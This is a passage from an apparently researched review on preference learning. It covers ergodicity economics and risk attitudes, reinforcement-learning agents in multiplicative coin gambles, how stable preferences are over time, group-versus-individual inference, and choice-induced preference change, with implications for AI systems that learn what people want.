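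Other kinds of test give more mixed evidence. *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) compared people who chose under time pressure with people who did not. Time pressure made no difference under additive dynamics, but under multiplicative dynamics it made people more likely to choose the option with faster growth. This suggests that the growth-maximising choice is intuitive, but it also means that people with time to think departed from it more often. In an earlier betting experiment by Haghani and Dewey, which Skjold and colleagues describe, players staked an average of about 15 per cent of their money when the Kelly stake was 20 per cent, though individual stakes varied widely.

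In *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries*, Berman and Kirstein (2021) studied payments whose size is certain but whose date is not. Suppose Alice can have $100 in exactly two months, or $100 after either one month or three, with equal probability. The certain option pays $50 a month. The uncertain option pays either $100 or $33 a month, an average of $67. But if she repeated the uncertain option many times, she would wait two months on average and so earn $50 a month. A growth maximiser is therefore indifferent between the options, whereas the standard theory of discounted utility predicts a preference for the uncertain date. Berman and Kirstein reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that people did not show this preference. When the uncertain option's two averages ($67 and $50 in Alice's case) were close together, people leaned neither way, as growth maximisation implies. When the averages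 were further apart, more people preferred the safer date, which neither theory predicts.

### The dispute over expected utility

Peters and Adamou draw a stronger conclusion than these experiments support. They argue that people who maximise expected utility are certain to lose utility over time, unless their utility function is the ergodicity transformation. The coin gamble provides a counterexample. A person with η = 2 stakes an eighth of her wealth, and in the long run her wealth grows by about 0.5 per cent a round. She may reasonably accept slightly slower growth than someone who stakes a quarter, because her chance of being behind after 100 rounds is 18 per cent instead of 31 per cent.

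Doctor and colleagues object that expected utility theory doesn't assume ergodicity. It ranks options by their possible outcomes and probabilities, which makes sense even for a choice someone faces only once, and it doesn't require anyone to actually receive the expected value. They also describe a case in which growth is a poor guide. A person has $10,000 and must go through three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 every round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of multiplying it by 10^−200,000. B leaves the person with $10 million with a probability above 0.999, while A is certain to leave her with less than a cent. Yet A has the higher average growth rate, because B's rare disaster is so extreme. Almost everyone would choose B. The example depends on there being only three rounds, since the disaster would be nearly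 certain to occur over 100,000 rounds. It therefore limits where growth maximisation applies but does not refute it for long repeated gambles.

They also object that Meder and colleagues analysed each choice as though it were the only one, even though participants knew that more choices would follow and that only the final sum counted. This affects how we should read the experiments, because a person with one fixed utility function may take the later choices into account. Suppose a player with logarithmic utility has $190 and can toss a coin that adds $50 or removes $40. She refuses a single toss because an even chance of $240 or $150 is worth the same to her as a certain √(240 × 150), or $189.74. If she knows that a second toss will be available, she accepts the first, because after a win she would have $240 and would want to toss again, and this plan is worth $190.07 to her.

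When the coin multiplies wealth, this player stakes a quarter every time, however many rounds remain. A far-sighted person with logarithmic utility can therefore look less cautious under additive dynamics than under multiplicative dynamics, and both experiments found a change in that direction. Skjold and colleagues reject a model of expected utility in which η is constant and people consider only the next change in wealth. Their result is strong evidence against that model, but it does not rule out a constant η in people who look further ahead.

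The harshest criticism of the programme is Toda's (2023) paper *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*. Toda compares growth maximisation with expected utility theory on how much to invest in shares. If shares return 4 percentage points a year more than a safe asset, with a volatility of 20 per cent, the fraction of wealth that maximises growth is 0.04/0.2² = 1, or all of it. Under expected utility theory the fraction is 1/η, which is the same when η is 1 but falls to half when η is 2. Toda concludes that growth maximisation adds nothing here and accuses the programme of producing few testable predictions. The second charge is hard to sustain, because an η of 0 in one setting and 1 in the other is a precise prediction that could have failed. Toda's more serious complaint is that growth maximisation does not explain how people divide their income between spending and saving over a lifetime,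 since, taken literally, it implies that someone who wanted only growth would never spend anything.

Ford and Kay argued in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (*Econ Journal Watch*, 2023) that ergodicity economics is traditional growth maximisation with a new metaphysical justification, and that no general theory of decisions can leave out psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) replied that the criticism applied only where there is no measurable uncertainty, whereas their model operates where uncertainty is large, and that its predictions in the laboratory differ from those of expected utility theory. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024), Ford and Kay answered that the reply had misread them and their criticism still stood.

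Much of this disagreement is about whether growth maximisation is a preference or something more basic. Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, treats it as a preference and works out which axioms a person's choices must satisfy if they maximise the long-run growth of wealth. Treating it as a preference seems better for anyone trying to learn what people want, because some people may want their wealth to grow as fast as possible while others want a steady income or enough to retire on. We cannot work out from the mathematics of the coin gamble which of them is right.

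### Mistaking circumstances for tastes

The coin gamble makes wealth non-ergodic, but that doesn't determine whether the player's preferences are ergodic. Suppose Alice's only aim with money is the fastest long-run growth, and this aim never changes and would be the same in every life she might have led. Her aim is then both stationary and ergodic, even though her wealth is neither. Conversely, someone on a fixed salary could have non-ergodic tastes that develop like a Pólya urn.

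Alice's choices can nevertheless look inconsistent. Suppose she has $100 and is offered two games. For each, she must decide at the start whether to play every round or none. In the first game, each coin toss adds $50 or removes $40, however much she has, and she can go into debt. In the second, each toss raises her wealth by 50 per cent or cuts it by 40 per cent. The first toss is the same in both games and would leave her with $150 or $60. She plays the first game because her wealth will grow by an average of $5 a round in the long run, and refuses the second because her wealth would shrink by about 5 per cent a round.

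A preference learner that records only the amounts at stake in the first toss will find that Alice accepted an offer and refused an identical one. If it treats each decision as a single bet, no single value of η fits both, because accepting implies that η is below about 0.49 and refusing implies that it is above. If she accepted and refused equally often, a learner using the usual model of noisy choice can infer either that her η is about 0.49, which makes her indifferent, or that her choices are random. Either way, it will predict a 50 per cent chance that she plays, although anyone who knew which game was on offer could predict her decision every time.

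The mistake could cost Alice money if the learner acted for her. Suppose it had watched only the first kind of game and concluded that she was indifferent to risk. If it then managed savings that grew like the second game, it would stake everything each round, and after 100 rounds it would most likely have 52 cents left of every $100. A learner that had watched only the second game would instead turn down additive gambles that she wanted.

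Outside the laboratory, a person's circumstances may be harder to observe. Peters and Adamou suggest that wealth dynamics are roughly additive for someone who lives on a wage and has no savings, and roughly multiplicative for someone with a large amount invested. If a system pooled data from both groups, it could mistake this difference in circumstances for a difference in personality.

The distance to ruin can have a similar effect. In *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026) study a bettor who maximises the expected logarithm of her final wealth, but who must stop and keep only a small remainder if her wealth falls below a threshold. For the continuous-time version of their model, they prove that the best stake is always lower than the Kelly stake if she could reach the threshold in the time available. With a 55 per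 cent chance of doubling each stake, the Kelly stake is 10 per cent of her wealth. Suppose the threshold leads her to stake 2 per cent instead. An observer who did not know about the threshold would use the paper's formula to infer a risk aversion of about 5, although her aim corresponds to a value of 1. A tenant one missed payment away from eviction might look more risk-averse than they are for the same reason.

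Sometimes a record of choices contains almost no information about risk preferences. A player with logarithmic utility who considers one toss at a time accepts the coin that adds $50 or removes $40 whenever she has more than $200. Above that level her choices are the same as those of someone who cares only about expected wealth. Price and Connaughton find this pattern in simulations of agents with known utility functions. As the agents become richer, those with different attitudes to risk end up making the same choices and become harder to tell apart.

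A learner can avoid many of these errors by recording the circumstances of each choice, including the person's wealth, how gains and losses scale, how many rounds remain and what happens if the money runs out. That may be enough to predict Alice's choices in both of her games, but not to show whether she has one aim or a separate taste for each kind of game. Only a third kind of game could distinguish these explanations. Price and Connaughton construct a family of gambles that lie between the additive and the multiplicative, and for most of these a growth maximiser would show an intermediate level of caution. Skjold and colleagues say it remains an open question whether people adapt to dynamics other than the two in their study. It would also be an error to attribute everything to circumstances, since their correlation of 0.44 suggests that some people are more cautious than others whatever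 the setting.

### Reinforcement learning and the coin gamble

A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises an expected sum of rewards, so we might expect it to lose the coin gamble too. Baumann and colleagues (2023) tested this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that InstructGPT's developers also chose. The agent started with 100 points, decided what share to stake each round, and received its gain or loss as the reward. After training on 100,000 episodes, it played 100 games of 1,000 rounds. Its median final score was 0.00025.

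The mean score over those 100 games was 115, and when the researchers ran the same policy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,000. A handful of lucky games accounted for nearly all of that mean. A few such games had occurred in training, and their enormous rewards had led the agent to assign high value to large stakes. Baumann and colleagues then retrained the agent, using the change in the logarithm of its score as the reward. The median score rose to 5,645, still well below the roughly 50,000 that a constant stake of one quarter would typically produce.

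Average-reward reinforcement learning does not solve the problem. Although it maximises the reward per step over an unlimited time, it still takes an expected value over all possible runs, as the 2026 tutorial by Baumann and colleagues explains. In the coin gamble, this removes the randomness before the averaging over time begins, leaving a steady gain of 5 per cent on whatever the agent stakes. Staking everything then appears to be the best policy.

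One of the three remedies the tutorial describes is to learn an ergodicity transformation from data. The algorithm uses a record of the agent's accumulated score to estimate how the size of the score's fluctuations depends on its level. It then constructs a function of the score whose fluctuations are equally large at every level, and trains the agent on changes in that function's value. In the coin gamble, the fluctuations are proportional to the score, so the right function is the logarithm. The method needs a whole record of scores before it can learn the transformation.

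Another remedy has the agent maximise (1 − λ) times the usual expected reward plus λ times the long-run growth rate, where the developer sets λ between 0 and 1. The algorithm estimates growth from the geometric mean of recent results within a single run. With λ = 1, it learns to win the coin gamble. The geometric mean is a valid estimate of growth under multiplicative dynamics, so the developer needs some idea of what kind of process the agent faces. So far the method works only when the agent chooses from a limited list of actions.

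The remaining approach, temporal training, leaves the reward unchanged and makes the agent face the same decision many times within each training episode, carrying its score forward. Suppose the agent can either keep its score or take a gamble that multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.6. An agent that maximises expected value takes the gamble until the chance of losing exceeds 56 per cent, whereas one that maximises growth stops at 44 per cent, so the two choose differently on a fair coin toss. Temporal training moves the agent's switching point towards the lower figure. It seems to work because very lucky runs become so rare in long episodes that the agent hardly ever encounters one. With unlimited training runs, the gamble would still have the higher expected final score, so the method may be less dependable than the other two.

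Researchers have tried these methods only in simple simulations, such as coin games, balancing a pole on a cart, moving an arm to a target and landing a small spacecraft. Baumann and colleagues note that in more complex settings the right transformation may vary with the agent's situation and actions, and that nobody yet has a good measure of how non-ergodic the standard test environments are.

All three remedies also take the reward as given. They can help an agent that already has the right reward earn it reliably over a single long run, which matters for a robot or an investment fund that gets only one, but they don't help it find out what a person wants. For example, if an assistant managed money for someone with η = 2 and used the logarithm because her investments grow multiplicatively, it would stake a quarter of her wealth when she would have chosen an eighth.

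## How far a person's preferences change over time

An investment assistant that correctly learned a client's η this year could be wrong about her in ten years if her attitude to risk changes. To find out how much preferences change, researchers have to question the same people more than once. They also have to account for people often answering the same question differently even when nothing about them has changed.

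### Ratings before and after an event

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models keep up with users whose preferences change, and found that the models often acted on outdated ones. To make their simulated users realistic, they also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Participants completed seven surveys about two weeks apart and gave 83,024 ratings in all. Each survey used a seven-point scale to measure the same 52 everyday preferences, about things such as food, daily rhythms, planning and risk.

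Participants also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, chose six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated those. At the next survey they reported whether the event had happened and rated the six again. Li and colleagues had complete ratings for 470 events that had happened or were under way. They counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. By this measure, 17.5 per cent of events changed preferences (95 per cent interval: 13.2 to 21.9 per cent), but the result depends heavily on the threshold.

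| Smallest move that counts | Share of events with two to five such moves | Average number of moves in those events | Average size of those moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 | 1.57 points |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 | 2.60 points |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 | 3.64 points |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 | 4.45 points |

None of these figures accounts for the variation we would see if people rated the same preferences twice with no event in between. If each rating had a 13 per cent chance of moving three points or more at random, independently of the others, about 18 per cent of events would pass the test even if no event had changed anything. Those events would contain 2.2 large moves on average, compared with the 2.6 that Li and colleagues observed, so the observed moves cluster more than independent noise would. The events may have caused this clustering, but so could a few participants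 who answered carelessly throughout.

Cancelled events offer a better comparison. Participants rated six preferences before every planned event, and the surveys recorded which events were later cancelled. Li and colleagues left cancelled and delayed events out of their main estimate. If ratings changed as much around cancelled events as around completed ones, we would have little reason to think the events caused the change.

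Even a corrected figure would not apply to preferences in general. Participants picked the six preferences they thought the event might affect, which probably raises the rate. The estimate also covers only two weeks, so some of the changes may have faded soon afterwards. The sample is unusual too. All but one of the 160 participants were under 40, 80 per cent were single, and 86.9 per cent reported working in data annotation or AI training. People whose work involves rating things may use a seven-point scale more consistently than others, or they may hurry through it.

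### The same question three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest of people's preferences between chatbot answers. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own chat histories, one that used personal information about them and one that didn't. Three days later, ten people repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them, or 68 per cent. Agreement was 74 per cent where they had first called one answer much better, and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better.

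People are unlikely to have changed what they want from a chatbot in three days, and a fixed preference can produce the same result. Someone who picks her favourite four times in five, on both occasions, will agree with herself 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula this corresponds to a constant score gap of about 1.4. Even a model that knew her scores perfectly could predict only 80 per cent of her choices. (This calculation leaves out ties, which the study allowed.)

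With 75 comparisons, the 95 per cent interval for the agreement rate is about 57 to 77 per cent, and it would be wider if we accounted for only ten people having made them. The difference between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless tested their reward model only on strong preferences, where it predicted 72.8 per cent of choices. This is close to the 74 per cent we would get right by predicting that people will repeat the strong preference they expressed three days earlier. A model that seems to be wrong about a quarter of the time may therefore be near the limit of what anyone could predict from one noisy judgment.

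### Attitudes that settle and attitudes that keep changing

It takes at least three interviews to separate noise in a person's answers from lasting change in their preferences. Noise weakens the correlation between answers from two interviews by the same amount however far apart the interviews are, whereas lasting changes accumulate and weaken it more as the gap grows.

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) uses this kind of evidence to compare two theories about attitudes. In the settled dispositions model, people form their outlook early in life. Later events may shift their answers temporarily, but the answers return to the same baseline. In the active updating model, new information changes people's attitudes, and the change lasts until something else changes them again.

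The models make different predictions for people interviewed every two years. If settled dispositions account for 65 per cent of the variation in answers and passing influences for the rest, answers will correlate at 0.65 over both two years and four. If people instead start from their last answer and update it, a correlation of 0.65 over two years will fall to 0.65², or 0.42, over four. Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 attitudes and behaviours in the General Social Survey, which interviewed panels of Americans three times each between 2006 and 2014. The results were complex but fitted settled dispositions somewhat better than active updating.

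Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, notes that researchers using short panel studies tend to conclude that lasting change is rare after the early years, while those using long ones find that attitudes change after major life transitions. Lersch proposes a model that allows for both early imprinting and later change, and applies it to six long-running panels.

Slow drift could explain part of the conflict. If an attitude correlates at 0.98 with its own value a year earlier, the correlation will be 0.92 after four years and 0.67 after twenty. Noise in people's answers might multiply each of these figures by 0.65. A researcher would then observe 0.62 after two years and 0.60 after four, which would suggest a settled disposition, but only 0.43 after twenty. An AI system that learned this attitude could rely on it for several years but not for a lifetime.

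Surveys that question new people each time are less informative about individuals. A country's average opinion can shift because people change their minds, or because younger people replace older ones who never changed theirs. Vaisey (2023), in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, describes how hard it is to separate the effects of age, survey date and generation. A person's age is the survey year minus their birth year, so researchers must estimate three effects from only two independent variables.

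A person whose answers vary around a steady average might hold a durable opinion and report it imprecisely, or she might have no ready-made opinion and construct a preference each time from whichever considerations come to mind. Kiley's dissertation, *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, investigates how common each pattern is across 544 questions from ten panels. An AI system could predict both kinds of person equally well from their averages, but only the first kind has a stored preference to discover.

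### Risk, time and social preferences

Economists have studied attitudes to risk for longer and in more people than almost any other preference. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 panels with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. The measures covered how willing people said they were to take risks, how often they said they did risky things, and what they chose in experimental tasks. The self-reports were more stable over time than the choices in experimental tasks, though stability also varied with age and with the area of life, such as investment or drinking. The measures agreed poorly with one another, so a person who seemed cautious on one might seem bold on another.

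By contrast, *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) found evidence of a general and stable factor of risk preference across 39 measures. The two findings are compatible, because combining measures averages out some of the noise in each. If a single task correlates at 0.4 with a repeat of itself, the average of ten such tasks will correlate at about 0.87 with a repeat, provided they all measure the same thing. The poor agreement that Bagaïni and colleagues found suggests that tasks often do not. An assistant that infers a client's attitude to risk from a few choices therefore relies on the less stable kind of evidence and may be measuring something specific to those choices.

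Preferences can change even when correlations over time are high, because these correlations measure whether people keep their places relative to one another. They would stay high if everyone became equally more cautious. In a dissertation, Bagaïni reports that self-reported willingness to take risks declines with age in several areas of life, although behavioural tasks do not show the decline that most theories predict. A system that only ranks clients by caution could ignore a decline that everyone shared, but a system that manages a single client's pension would have to account for it.

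The same dissertation includes meta-analyses of differences between age groups in time preferences (how people weigh the present against the future) and social preferences (how much they care about what others receive). These comparisons have the problem Vaisey describes. If 70-year-olds are more patient than 30-year-olds, they may have become more patient with age, or their generation may always have been more patient.

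### Stable tastes and changing circumstances

Everything so far assumes that a lasting change in what people choose reflects a change in what they want. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker rejected that assumption in their 1977 article *De gustibus non est disputandum* and proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar across people. As Li and colleagues summarise the argument, what looks like a change in taste is the result of accumulated experience with a good.

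Stigler and Becker used music as an example. They argued that people want recordings and concerts only for the enjoyment they can produce from them, using their own time and skill, and that listening builds this skill. In a simplified version of their model, Alice's enjoyment equals her hours of listening multiplied by her skill. If a year of listening raises her skill from 1 to 3, she needs only a third as much time to get the same enjoyment, so she may well listen more. Most people would say that she had acquired a taste for music, but Stigler and Becker would say that she wanted the same thing as before and had become better at producing it.

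The main argument for this view is that it forces researchers to look for causes. Anyone can explain a change in behaviour after the fact by saying that tastes changed, but researchers can try to measure prices, incomes and skills. The ergodicity experiments give this approach some support, since people's apparent attitudes to risk changed within a single visit when the gamble changed. The main objection is that an unmeasured stock of skill can explain anything too. If Alice gives up jazz for opera, we can always say her opera skill must have grown.

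Choices alone often cannot decide between the two views. A fixed taste combined with growing skill can imply exactly the same listening habits as a taste that grows with exposure. Other evidence could help:

- Researchers could measure skill separately, for example by testing how well people recognise musical forms. If people's choices changed a great deal while their skill, income, prices and information stayed the same, the stable-tastes view would have trouble explaining it.
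- They could announce a future price rise. Someone who listens partly to build up skill for later has less reason to do so if concerts are about to become expensive, so she should cut back before the price changes. Someone whose taste simply follows exposure, and who does not plan for this, has no reason to cut back early.
- They could ask people to predict their own preferences. If people know that they are building up skill, they should foresee much of the change it will bring.

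Research has found that people expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they turn out to. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin named this projection bias in 2003. Participants in the *HorizonBench* study forecast their own ratings up to twelve weeks ahead, so the data allow a direct test for this bias. If it is present, the forecasts should change less over time than the ratings people later gave. Such a result would count against the idea that people plan their own skills far ahead. It would not refute the claim that tastes themselves are stable, because people could also fail to foresee how much their skills will improve.

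A system that only has to predict how much Alice will listen next month can use either account, as long as it considers her past listening. The choice matters more if the system advises her about an experience she has never had. If her tastes are stable, she can ask how much she would enjoy opera after learning to appreciate it, and treat the answer as information about the preferences she already has. If exposure would change her tastes, she might judge the result by different preferences from the ones she has now.

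### Differences between people and changes within one person

Long records of individuals are rare, so researchers often use differences between people to predict how one person will behave. The psychologist Peter Molenaar challenged this practice in a 2004 manifesto. According to *Person, Population, Mechanism* (Lundh, 2023), he argued that patterns of variation between people apply to variation within a person only under strict conditions, which psychological processes hardly ever meet.

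*Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* (Heino, Knittle and colleagues, 2021) gives two conditions for ergodicity: everyone must follow the same dynamical laws, and each person's behaviour must be stationary. The paper uses smoking to show how implausible ergodicity can be. If smoking were ergodic, a survey in which 20 per cent of people smoked would imply that everyone smokes for 20 per cent of their life. The first condition needs careful interpretation, because Pólya urns that follow an identical rule still settle on different shares of each colour.

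Relationships between two variables can mislead even more than averages. For example, people who type faster tend to make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but any one person makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual. *Disentangling within- and between-subject correlations in cognitive models* describes the correlation from a single survey as a weighted sum of the correlation between people's long-run averages and the correlation within people over time. The weights depend on how much of the variation in each variable comes from stable differences between people.

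The same thing could happen with preferences about chatbot answers. Users who generally like more detail might also like more technical language, with a correlation of 0.5 between people. But when a user wants more detail than usual, it may be because the topic is new to her, so she also wants plainer language. Suppose the correlation within people is therefore −0.3. If stable differences between people account for 70 per cent of the variation in both preferences, the correlation in a survey will be 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−0.3) = 0.26. A system that learned from the survey would respond to Alice's request for more detail by making its language more technical, when she wanted it plainer.

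Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, measured how much the correlation between two variables within one person over time differs from the correlation across people on one occasion. They reanalysed six studies in which people had repeatedly reported their moods or symptoms, or had their heartbeat recorded.

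In one study, 78 people rated their feelings four times a day for 30 days. The correlation between depressed mood and worry averaged 0.71 across people but 0.40 within each person over time. For fear and avoidance, the figures were 0.46 and 0.23, and a few people were less likely to avoid things when they were afraid. Fisher and colleagues made nine comparisons of this kind across six samples. The average correlations across people and within each person agreed fairly well in four comparisons, all between positive and negative moods, and disagreed in the other five.

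The means also agreed for 14 of 15 variables, but we learn little from this. The average of the column means and the average of the row means both equal the average of the whole grid, so they have to be close.

Fisher and colleagues' most quoted finding is that correlations varied two to four times as much between people as between occasions. Ellen Hamaker and Oisín Ryan objected that the two spreads are not comparable. Each occasion's correlation comes from dozens of people, mostly the same ones every time, so the spread between occasions is largely sampling error and does not measure how much individuals differ. Fisher and colleagues answered in *Reply to Hamaker and Ryan*, treating the variation between occasions as instability over time.

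The objection undermines the ratio, but not the evidence that people differ. Each person in the 78-person study gave about 130 ratings. If everyone had the same underlying correlation between depressed mood and worry, sampling error alone would give the individual estimates a standard deviation of roughly 0.08. The actual standard deviation was 0.22, and it was still 0.21 after Fisher and colleagues removed the tendency of each rating to resemble the one before.

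Other psychologists have found similar discrepancies between groups and individuals. Lundh describes work in which Molenaar and Cynthia Campbell repeatedly gave people a questionnaire designed to measure the "Big Five" personality traits. Across a population, answers to such questionnaires fall into five groups that vary together, but each person's answers over time fell into two, three or four. *When Average Isn't Good Enough* (Gloster, Nadler and colleagues, 2024) found that average trends over eight weeks of therapy poorly represented the changes in 51 individual patients. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, a study of more than 4,000 people, found that some relationships between brain activity and behaviour across people were reversed within individuals.

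Data from groups can still help us understand individuals. Adolf and Fried point out in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* that a process that fails the full test of ergodicity can pass it once researchers account for how people differ or change. In the chatbot example, separating each user's usual preferences from her departures from them would recover the negative correlation. Adolf and Fried add that random assignment can achieve something similar by design, since a clinical trial can estimate a drug's average effect within people even if they differ in ways nobody has measured.

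Most of these studies concern moods, symptoms and abilities, so they are a reason to suspect a similar gap in preferences but don't show how large it is. The *HorizonBench* ratings could help measure it, because 160 people rated the same 52 preferences seven times. Researchers could check whether preferences that are correlated across people also rise and fall together within each person. But a correlation based on one person's seven ratings of each preference has a standard error of around 0.4, so researchers would have to pool everyone's changes to get a precise answer. That answer would describe the average participant better than any particular one.

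## Whether choices and experiences leave lasting marks on preferences

Repeated surveys can show that a person's preferences have changed, but not whether a different past would have led to different preferences. To test for path dependence, researchers need to check whether people with different earlier experiences still have different preferences long afterwards. Ideally, those experiences differ by chance, because otherwise the preference may have come first. People who already love opera, for example, go to more operas. Researchers need to wait because an experience may affect only the answers people give soon after it. Even a difference that lasts for years may be fading slowly, so the best evidence would show it levelling off above zero.

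The before-and-after ratings from Li and colleagues do not meet this standard, because participants chose the events themselves and the follow-up came after only two weeks.

### Preferences formed while answering

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between pairs of bets and to put a price on each bet. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The usual explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the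 odds.

Psychologists call a preference "constructed" if a person forms it while answering a question instead of recalling it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people who judge AI answers often construct their preferences, especially when the criterion is as vague as "helpful". They distinguish constructed preferences from non-attitudes, which are answers people give when they have no opinion but have to say something. A constructed preference still contains some information about what the person cares about.

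Constructed preferences need not be path-dependent. Alice might always choose the safer of two bets when asked to pick one, and always put a higher price on the riskier one when asked to price them, whatever had happened to her before.

In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec came closer to testing whether past experiences shape preferences. They asked business students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Because the digits are effectively random, they must have caused the difference. Ariely and colleagues suggested that the influence of an arbitrary first price could persist because people keep later prices consistent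 with it. That would be a form of path dependence, but the students named their prices minutes after seeing the digits, so the experiment cannot show that the influence lasts for months. The effect itself is also in doubt, because Drew Fudenberg and colleagues in 2012 and Zacharias Maniadis and colleagues in 2014 found much weaker effects in similar experiments.

### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm reported that after people chose between two similarly attractive household items, they rated the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. Dozens of experiments found the same result. Many psychologists attributed it to cognitive dissonance, arguing that people feel uncomfortable about giving up something attractive and reduce the discomfort by changing their minds about the options.

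Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that the same result can appear when nobody's preferences change. Suppose Alice rates two paintings at 5 out of 10, but her ratings are imprecise and she really values one at 5.5 and the other at 4.5. She picks the one she likes better 80% of the time. When she rates them again, her new ratings will on average match her real values, so the painting she chose will lead by an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 points. The usual analysis would attribute this lead to the choice, although it only revealed what she already preferred.

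Chen and Risen had some participants rate everything twice before choosing. Their ratings still moved towards the options they later chose, so choosing could not have caused the shift. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, reviewed this problem and reproduced the false effect of choice on preferences by simulating people with fixed preferences.

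Chen and Risen also claimed to prove that the usual design always produces a false effect in this direction. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof is wrong in general, although the claim holds when the two first ratings are equal. If Alice had first rated the same paintings 6 and 4, her second ratings would on average be closer together. The gap in favour of the painting she chose would change on average by 0.8 × (1 − 2) + 0.2 × (−1 + 2), or −0.6 points. The usual design is therefore unreliable, but its bias does not always favour the theory.

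Later researchers designed experiments that avoid the problem. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 of these experiments, with 2,191 participants, and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no sign that unpublished failures could explain it. This is good evidence that choosing can change how much people say they like something, but few researchers have checked whether the change lasts.

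*Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (Sharot, Fleming and colleagues, 2012) is one of the few studies to test whether the effect of choices on preferences lasts for years. In it, 39 students rated 80 holiday destinations. Nineteen of them then chose between pairs of destinations, while a computer chose at random for the other 20. When students chose between destinations they had rated equally, their ratings of the ones they picked went up. The computer's choices had no such effect. Two and a half to three years later, 18 of the students rated the destinations again, and the nine who had made their own choices still rated their picks higher than they had at the start.

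It would be surprising if one hypothetical choice, made in a few seconds among many others, still affected someone three years later, and nine people are too few to establish it. The students also picked the destinations themselves, so their existing preferences may have contributed. To estimate by how much, Sharot and colleagues had the comparison group choose freely at the end of the study. Ratings had already risen for the destinations this group went on to choose, though by less, so existing preferences explained part of the effect. This comparison also came from only nine people.

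In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) randomised real choices without deceiving anyone. They offered people a lottery alongside one that was plainly worse or plainly better, so that nearly everyone chose or rejected the first lottery as planned. Participants then decided between that lottery and a new one, with real money at stake. Among the 586 people in the main analysis, those who had chosen the eight test lotteries picked them again 6.05 times on average, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times. The experiment therefore found no effect of earlier choices on later ones. However, lotteries have stated prizes and odds, so people may have less need to consult their past choices than when they judge a painting. The first choices were also easy, so the experiment does not test the effect of difficult ones.

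### Swapped answers

Another way to randomise someone's apparent choice is to deceive them about what they chose. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, used a card trick to hand them the other photograph, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not notice the switch and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this failure to notice choice blindness.

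Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same thing with people comparing AI answers, the kind of judgment developers use in RLHF. Fifty online participants each judged 20 pairs. On four of these, Wu then presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected and asked them to justify it. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 per cent went undetected, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

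Wu sorted the participants' written reasons using AI models and checked the results by hand. In 21 per cent of the swapped cases, people gave reasons that fitted only the answer they had rejected. One participant had picked a response linking Lucifer to the planet Venus, but then praised the other response's claim that the "Morning Star" is the brightest object after the sun and moon. In another 34.5 per cent, the reasons still described the original choice, and in 35.5 per cent they were too vague to match either answer. People can therefore explain a choice they never made, which suggests that they have weak access to their reasons and that a written justification is poor evidence of what led to a choice. But about a third of the time, they seemed to remember something of the answer they had preferred.

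None of this shows that anyone's preferences changed. Wu did not ask participants to judge the same pairs again, so someone who defended the answer they had not chosen might have picked their original answer a minute later. Wu argues that choice blindness changes preferences as well as hiding them, but the evidence for this comes from earlier experiments on faces and politics.

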